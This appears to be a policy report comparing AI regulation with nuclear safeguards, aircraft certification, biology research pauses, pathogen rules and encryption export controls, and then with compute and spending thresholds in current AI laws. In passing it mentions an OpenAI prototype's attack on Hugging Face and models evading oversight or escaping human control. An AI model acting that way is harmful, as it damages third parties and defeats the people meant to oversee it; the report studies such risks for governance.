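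Nuclear safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s and involved about 3,000 field visits annually. They are affordable because the material is easy to monitor. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come from large, specialised plants, emit detectable radiation, and don't multiply when moved. Physics also sets a minimum amount for a bomb. An inspector who can account for nearly every kilogram therefore knows a good deal about whether a state could be building a weapon at its declared sites.

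### Compute compared with uranium

Of the inputs to AI, compute is the easiest to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing it. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count the chips in them, and a few companies control the supply of the most advanced ones.

A rough calculation shows how accounting for compute might work. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer could complete it in 90 days with about 32,000 chips. A company that owns 100,000 such chips has 9 million chip-days available over the same period. If its records account for only 6 million, the other 3 million would be enough for an undeclared training run.

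But chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh plutonium independently, but can't tell by looking at a chip what it computed last month. To learn how the company used its 6 million chip-days, the inspector has to trust its records or install monitoring in advance. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. Counting them doesn't show which they are doing, and for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, that matters more than how many chips there are.

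A trained model also differs from nuclear material because a thief can copy it without removing anything. Material accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is 8 kg short. After a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has them and the chip accounts still balance. Detecting the theft therefore depends on security around the weights.

The most serious weakness is that no fixed amount of compute makes a model dangerous. The plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design is the same every year. But researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the training run above would need an eighth as much compute, and 4,000 chips could do it in 90 days. The run would then fall below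 the regulator's original threshold, and repeatedly lowering the threshold to catch such runs would cover more and more companies, most of them doing nothing alarming.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They are therefore right about models that others can reproduce cheaply a year or two later, but chips are still a bottleneck for anyone trying to build the most capable model first. Counting chips is a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors, as long as officials don't treat the count as a measure of danger. It could also help states check that others are keeping an agreement, though they would need evidence of how the chips were used.

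### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

In the United States, a new type of airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By law, the agency issues one only after finding that the design meets its minimum standards. The manufacturer shows this through analyses, ground tests and flight tests. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should be extremely improbable, which means a chance of around one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer also needs approval for significant changes to the design, and the FAA can ground aircraft already in service.

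The FAA delegates some of these checks, as Congress allows. Since 2009, Boeing has had an internal organisation whose members act on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. It had about 1,500 members at the time of the MAX crashes, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Delegation saves money and lets people who know the aircraft do the checks. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that doing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

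Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX took five years and, according to Elwell, 110,000 hours of FAA staff time. The aircraft had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. US authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

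Official inquiries found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but important parts of the agency didn't learn of the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and that nobody there had assessed the system as a whole. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

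The FAA had also handed over more of the work as certification went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found. This would have mattered less if Boeing's representatives had felt free to speak up. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report. Some of the representatives knew about it, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

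One inquiry, by a committee the transport secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound. That is hard to reconcile with the other inquiries' findings unless the procedures themselves were at fault. When Congress changed the law later that year, it kept delegation but let the FAA approve individual representatives, prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them, and restricted delegation for new safety-critical features until the agency had reviewed those features.

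An AI regulator could sensibly let a developer's staff run many of the tests, since they know the model best and have the equipment. The MAX case suggests that the regulator itself should decide which risks matter, require developers to report late changes, and employ enough experts to question the results. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators offer some independence for less money than a full government workforce, though they can also face pressure if the developer chooses and pays them.

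### Should AI have an FAA?

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes modelling frontier AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. It compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would run the tests. The government could block a model's deployment if it found the danger unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. The rules would apply to Anthropic, but also to competitors with less money to spend on compliance.

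His plan is stricter about delegation than the system it imitates, because it requires a third party to evaluate the model. The comparison is weaker on standards. Engineers can estimate the chance that an aircraft part will fail because they understand the physics and have long records of accidents and repairs, but nobody can calculate the chance per hour that a frontier model will escape human control. A requirement to meet "high standards of safety" leaves most of the difficult decisions to whoever writes the tests.

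Amodei says that rigid lists of safety requirements in Anthropic's own voluntary policies could easily direct 95% of the compliance effort to matters of little importance, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the lists. A company can revise its policy much faster than Congress can amend a law. This is a good argument for letting an expert agency update the tests, though it also gives the agency more discretion.

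Timing is a bigger difficulty. Aviation authorities can concentrate on when an aircraft enters service, because few people are in danger while it remains a prototype. A frontier model can do serious harm before release, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face, and it may already be helping to build its successor. Amodei describes a power to block or reverse deployment. Unless that includes deployment inside the company, a developer could obey the rule and still take the risks that most concern the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". A five-year review like the MAX's would also be useless for models that developers replace within months.

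A developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers faster than airlines can ground a fleet. But once the developer has published the model's weights, neither it nor the government can recall the copies. Almost all the protection for open models therefore has to come before release, which makes testing mistakes more serious, whether they clear a dangerous model or block a safe one.

Amodei himself thinks the aviation model may not be enough for long. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He doesn't want to adopt them yet because they would be hard to design well until the dangers are clear. Nuclear safeguards apply to enriched uranium while it is still inside the plant, before any product is sold, and the closest equivalent for AI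 would be oversight of training and internal use. But a government could begin that kind of inspection now without claiming the power to stop training or internal use.

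## Pauses and export limits: biology and cryptography

Chemical and nuclear inspectors let production continue. Scientists and governments have gone further with two other dual-use technologies. They have paused biological experiments, restricted who may handle dangerous microbes, and tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the United States. One seven-month pause on experiments did little visible harm, but the encryption export limits were still weakening website security 15 years after the government dropped them.

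### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, but held back after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

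In July 1974, in the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Other work could continue, though the letter urged caution with animal DNA in general. The pause was to last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards", and the letter called for an international meeting to begin that evaluation. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

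About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still wanted to postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments.

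In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that institutions had to follow if they took its money. Companies followed them voluntarily. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. The weakened bacteria proved as feeble as scientists had hoped, and nobody fell ill. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval. Human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982.

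Nobody can say how much harm the pause prevented. James Watson, who signed the letter, later thought the scientists had overreacted. The delay sacrificed little, partly because, as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged, the technique had no practical application yet. The guidelines outlasted the pause and remain in force 50 years later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cut red tape for low-risk work but extend to all biohazards. The NIH (2026) table of changes shows that these would include natural microbes that cause human disease, which the current guidelines cover only if someone has modified them.

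### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed kind makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, so that scientists can recognise dangerous mutations if they appear in nature. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus would infect a laboratory worker, who would then carry it outside.

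Two accidents at US government laboratories in 2014, one with anthrax and one with bird flu, made the argument more urgent. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for work that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It also stopped existing work under government contracts and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. The pause covered any influenza virus, including mild ones, according to a US government question-and-answer sheet. It therefore affected some research on better vaccines for seasonal flu, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

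The pause stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them one by one, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Exemptions were meant for work that public health or national security urgently required. Nearly half the projects qualified, so either the original definition was too broad or the exemptions were too easy to get.

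The pause had no set end date. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took three years and two months. Under the December 2017 framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals to create enhanced versions of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The work had to be scientifically sound, its benefits had to justify its risks, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to get the answer.

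Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the framework a small step forward but thought the last condition was a loophole, because some questions can only be answered by a dangerous experiment and a researcher who asks one of them will always meet the condition. He also wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded work. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, replied to critics of the research that nature will produce enhanced viruses anyway and that scientists need to stay ahead. Both men were arguing about probabilities that the three-year pause had done little to help estimate.

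The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, but President Trump ordered it replaced on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. His executive order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026), a partisan attack on such research, correctly notes that this was a suspension until a new policy was ready, though many people took it for a ban. White House officials had 120 days to write the new policy but approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

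The new policy includes a ban, but only on federal funding. The government will not pay for research that seeks or achieves any of seven kinds of outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. These outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and reviving an extinct pathogen. Borderline projects go to an independent review body. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026). Institutions must check all their life-science research against the policy, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

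Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomes the policy's breadth, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. Lipsitch, who wants strict rules, worries that the policy could be too lax or too severe because its wording leaves so much to the officials who apply it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, researchers find it hard to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, an odd target for a policy against pandemics because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

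*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reported in August that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. The policy leaves the gap that Lipsitch complained about in 2017. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that, by the policy's own account, only a new statute could stop all American organisations from doing or funding such work.

### Dangerous pathogens

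The rules on "select agents" restrict access to dangerous microbes and toxins but mostly let scientists choose their experiments. They were prompted by the case of Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist ties who ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail in 1995. No law banned owning them, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud for lying about his laboratory. Congress responded with a law in 1996, and from 1997 anyone sending or receiving listed agents had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

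The first version had a hole in it. After someone posted anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax, and the CDC could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 therefore covered possession as well. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, sets out the main requirements:

- laboratories must register, meet safety and security standards, and accept inspections;
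- everyone with access must pass a government background check, which excludes people such as fugitives and convicted felons;
- laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases;
- officials must review the list at least every two years.

At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list, from Ebola virus to much less dangerous organisms. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous. They chose 13, and laboratories that hold any of these now need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing checks on staff. These requirements were partly a response to the anthrax letters, since the spores seem to have come from a federal laboratory, where locks against outsiders would not have helped.

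The effect on security is uncertain. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and no reports of theft. The only confirmed loss was a package that a shipping company had destroyed. However, a theft could go unnoticed, because a thief can grow a new culture from a few cells and leave the original vial in the freezer. Many of the listed microbes also live in soil or animals, where a trained person can find them.

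Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure the laws' harm to science. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and compared the counts with research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
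|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose because the government was spending heavily on defence against bioterrorism. But the cost per paper also rose, by a factor of two to five, as estimated by Dias and colleagues, who acknowledged that their data were uncertain. Papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

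Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive with or without the rules. A sudden increase in funding also tends to pay for new buildings and beginners before it produces papers. Morse is not neutral, because he worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, and helped design the first version, but his objections are sound. The study shows that research became less productive per dollar after 2002, but not how much of the decline the rules caused.

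Surveys give a less dramatic picture. About 40% of researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules hampered their collaborations. Yet in another survey, conducted in 2007 and 2008, 93% of the biodefence researchers who replied said the government should regulate these agents. Only 39% of those invited replied, and scientists who had given up the work would not have been on the mailing list.

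Germany had no comparable attack and passed no special law. It relied on its existing health and safety rules, some of which date from 1900 and require scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state licence. This approach treats bioterrorism as part of the problem of infectious disease.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The strength of a well-designed cipher depends mainly on the length of its key in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a billion keys a second needs 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and far longer than the age of the universe for 128.

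US law long treated encryption as a weapon, so exporters needed permission from the State Department. The controls were meant to let intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

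The Clinton administration also tried to preserve the government's ability to read encrypted communications at home. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. The chip used an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of each device's master key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Each call carried a block of data that identified the device to investigators, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check. There were only 65,536 possible checksums, so this took his equipment less than an hour on average. The call was then still encrypted, but investigators could not listen in. Few customers wanted the chip, especially foreign customers, who would have had to trust the US government with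 their keys. The administration abandoned it within a few years.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter, so he sued in 1995 to challenge the export rules. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. In May 1999 a divided appeals court agreed, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective check by a court. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Bernstein case therefore left no binding appeals ruling, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

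By then the controls were failing for practical reasons too. The rules allowed the export of printed books, so volunteers shipped the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, to Europe on paper and scanned it back in. At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls, and at first it allowed 56-bit exports only to companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products of any key length to most countries after a single technical review.

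The limits did help the intelligence agencies somewhat, because most people use whatever security comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s that security was weak in exported versions. Determined criminals and foreign governments could easily find something better, so the controls worked best against the people who interested the agencies least.

They also did damage that lasted. Web servers had to support the weak export keys so that they could talk to foreign browsers, and many went on supporting them long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

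1. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts a browser's request for a secure connection and changes it into a request for export-grade encryption.
2. The server, which still supports the old setting, replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. A flaw in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker works out the matching private key, which took about $100 of rented computing time, and reads the traffic.

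Public keys of this type need many more bits than ordinary keys for the same strength, so 512 is weak. A related attack the same year, Logjam, put 7% of the million most popular websites at risk. In 2016, another attack, DROWN, affected a third of secure web servers. American users were also exposed, although the government had designed the weak settings for foreigners.

### The four cases compared

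| Case | What it restricted | Planned end | Main gap | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | Assessment of the hazards | Relied on consent | The scientists who proposed it, and their colleagues |
| Gain-of-function | Publicly funded work with certain results | A new policy | Private and foreign funding | Virologists, including some working on vaccines; later, tuberculosis researchers |
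| Select agents | Possession of listed organisms and toxins | None, but regular review | Microbes found in nature | Laboratories and research funders |
| Encryption | Exports above a set strength | None | Foreign products | US companies, then web users everywhere |

A biologist in 1974 could tell from the letter whether a planned experiment was covered. The 2026 policy instead requires a forecast of how an experiment might affect society, which is much harder to judge, and cautious administrators will tend to refuse. The encryption rules were precise, since anyone could count the bits in a key, but they still went out of date because 40 bits protected less every year as computers got faster. A fixed compute threshold for AI would go out of date in much the same way.

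The 1974 pause ended on time largely because the scientists who called for it had arranged the meeting that would replace it. The pauses of 2014 and 2025 depended on officials finishing a policy, and the officials faced no consequences when they took years. A suspension that lapses on a fixed date unless renewed would put the burden of delay on the government, but it may end before anyone understands the danger.

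The encryption controls failed because foreign suppliers could easily write and copy strong encryption. Export controls can cause some delay at the AI frontier, where chips are still a bottleneck, but very little for models that anyone can already download. Courts treated source code as speech, but whether they would treat a model's weights the same way is unsettled. Nobody can read a file of weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

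The biggest difference from the biological cases is money. NIH could pause recombinant DNA and gain-of-function work by attaching conditions to its grants, but frontier developers pay for their own research, so a government would need a law or their consent to pause them. Consent was also easier to get in 1974, because Berg's colleagues were competing for prizes and had no product to sell, while AI developers have customers, investors and rivals, and each month of delay costs them revenue.

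Biologists also knew which experiments they wanted to put off. A short list of forbidden AI experiments is much harder to write, because a single training run gives a model many abilities at once, some of them unplanned. Automated AI research is easier to define, but it can consist of thousands of routine coding tasks that each look harmless. A regulator who wanted to copy the 1974 letter would first have to find out from developers which of those tasks matter.

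## Deciding which developers must report, and what

A regulator that wants developers to explain which research tasks matter must first decide which developers to ask. California, New York and the European Union all start with the amount of computation used to train a model. Officials can check this number, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. These laws also define reportable incidents narrowly, so they probably did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

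### Whom the present laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These companies must all publish basic facts about each new model at release and report the most serious incidents. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures.

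The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

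Engineers estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU line catches it, but California's doesn't unless post-training more than doubles the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU line, although V3 rivalled leading American models when it appeared in December 2024.

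Both thresholds will go out of date as training becomes more efficient. At the rate Epoch estimated in 2024, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. California's law would then no longer cover models as capable as those it covers today. The EU's lower threshold would cover them for longer, but it would also cover many models that are no longer among the most capable.

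A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. California uses revenue to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department, but this also spares some that can. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world, sell nothing, and never have to publish a safety framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but replaces revenue with spending, so the law would cover developers that had also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better test than revenue because it reflects what a company is building.

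### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should cover large developers regardless of which models they train. Their main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold. o1 reasoned before answering and did better the longer it was allowed to think. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning, but no training threshold counts the compute a model uses to reason when answering a question.

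Even the amount of compute used in training is open to dispute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count compute used to produce artificial training data, or compute used in a run that failed and was restarted. A model that keeps learning after release would have no final total. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the case of a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A regulator relying on compute could miss this early form of recursive self-improvement.

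A law could instead cover developers whose models have specific dangerous capabilities. Experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a model may acquire them halfway through training. Worse, developers would have a reason not to test, since a company that never checked whether its model could help design a pathogen would never come under the law. Capability tests are safer for deciding what precautions a developer must take once the law covers it.

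Some risks don't come from any single model. Spies might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable model with no knowledge of biology might work with a weaker one that has a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but supervise a bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Frontier developers are more like banks because of their constant updates and shared internal systems.

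The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Covered companies might have to disclose new capabilities at regular intervals, and major decisions in between. This would avoid the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

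The table applies four rules to invented developers, assuming that each releases its model in Europe.

| Developer | California | EU | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $40 billion revenue, $10 billion on AI research | All duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $2 billion on AI research | Some duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
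| Follower: 4 × 10²⁵ operations, $5 billion revenue, $600 million on AI research | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Efficient laboratory: 8 × 10²⁴ operations, $50 million revenue, $80 million on AI research | Missed | Only if the Commission adds it | Missed | Missed |

The hardest case for a spending rule is a laboratory that builds capable models cheaply. If cheap models become able to help with biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss most of the people who could misuse them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in society's defences. This gap matters less for a reporting rule, because a dangerous capability will usually appear first at one of the richest developers, whose reports could warn the government before cheaper models have the same capability.

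A company might also split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. Bank regulators and labour courts already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers an attempt would be easy to spot. The sample law's vague definition of covered research is a bigger problem. It includes research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like reasoning, and a company with many AI products could label some of this research as ordinary development. Auditors would have to check the labels, though they are used to disputes about what counts as research spending.

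Existing laws mix the two approaches. SB 53 uses a model's compute to decide who is covered, then puts duties on the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended in May that the administration choose developers rather than models for review, because a system's abilities come from a combination of models, surrounding software and compute. The group's August blueprint still covers a developer only if it has a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. A better rule would cover a company that passes either a compute threshold or a high spending threshold. It would include the start-up in the table and keep covering a big developer that learned to train its best models with less compute.

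### When research counts as automated

A law could also apply to automated AI research itself, whoever does it, but much AI research is ordinary software work.

Suppose a training run crashes and an engineer asks a coding assistant to find the fault. The assistant corrects a line in the program that feeds data to the chips, and the engineer reads the correction and restarts the run. AI has helped to build a better AI, but few people would want developers to report such a fix to a regulator.

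Now suppose the assistant monitors the run by itself, finds that the chips are idle a sixth of the time, and rewrites the program to keep them busy. A 90-day run then takes 75 days. Nobody reads the new code, because the run is going well. This is still a repair to a training pipeline, but it has brought the next model forward by two weeks.

Other cases are just as hard to classify. A model may write practice problems for its successor and grade the answers, which is a routine part of post-training. It may propose 50 experiments from which a researcher chooses three, or help another company design a faster chip that every developer will later buy. A definition broad enough to include all of these would cover most of the industry's daily work, but one limited to research without any human involvement would exclude them all, and a developer could avoid it by adding a token human approval.

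*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar split among observers. Some see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see only an extension of existing software tools. A legal definition that assumed either view might prove wrong within a few years.

Companies write their own definitions. OpenAI describes an AI "research intern" as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an expert several days. OpenAI reports that its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. The definition covers how hard the tasks are but not how carefully anyone checks the results, which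 matters more to a government worried about losing control.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers report on human oversight directly. Its test asks whether:

- people can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process;
- the amount and speed of the work leave them time to assess each piece;
- they have enough information and resources to judge safety;
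- the review procedures keep people in real control of decisions.

One developer's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) might produce 2,000 code changes a day. Ten engineers approve them all, but each can properly examine only 40 a day, so at most 20% of the changes get a real review. If the agents double their output and the company hires nobody, that maximum falls to 10%. A regulator could track the share of changes that get a real review from quarter to quarter without deciding exactly where automated research begins.

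Automated research is therefore better used as a topic for reports than as a test of which companies must report. If its definition is slightly wrong, a company that is already covered will file a poor statistic, but if that definition decided coverage, the government might not hear from the company at all. One pending federal bill partly addresses the problem by requiring reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

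### Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it tests for severe risks, what results would make it act, and what it would then do. Under SB 53, the framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

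The company still writes the rules it has to follow, so a cautious developer that makes strict promises takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards that every framework must meet, and wouldn't let protection fall below the level already reached. That would fix the unfairness to careful companies, but it would turn a disclosure rule into regulation of safety practice, a much bigger step that needs a regulator with real expertise.

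California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

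A short deadline gets help to victims sooner, but the first report will often be wrong because engineers who are still trying to contain an attack may not know which model was responsible or how it got out. A sensible rule would require a brief notice within a few days and a full account later, so that the company doesn't have to guess to meet the deadline.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who makes models more capable may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, though dangerous conduct may be legal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting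 channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override certain state laws, including California's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

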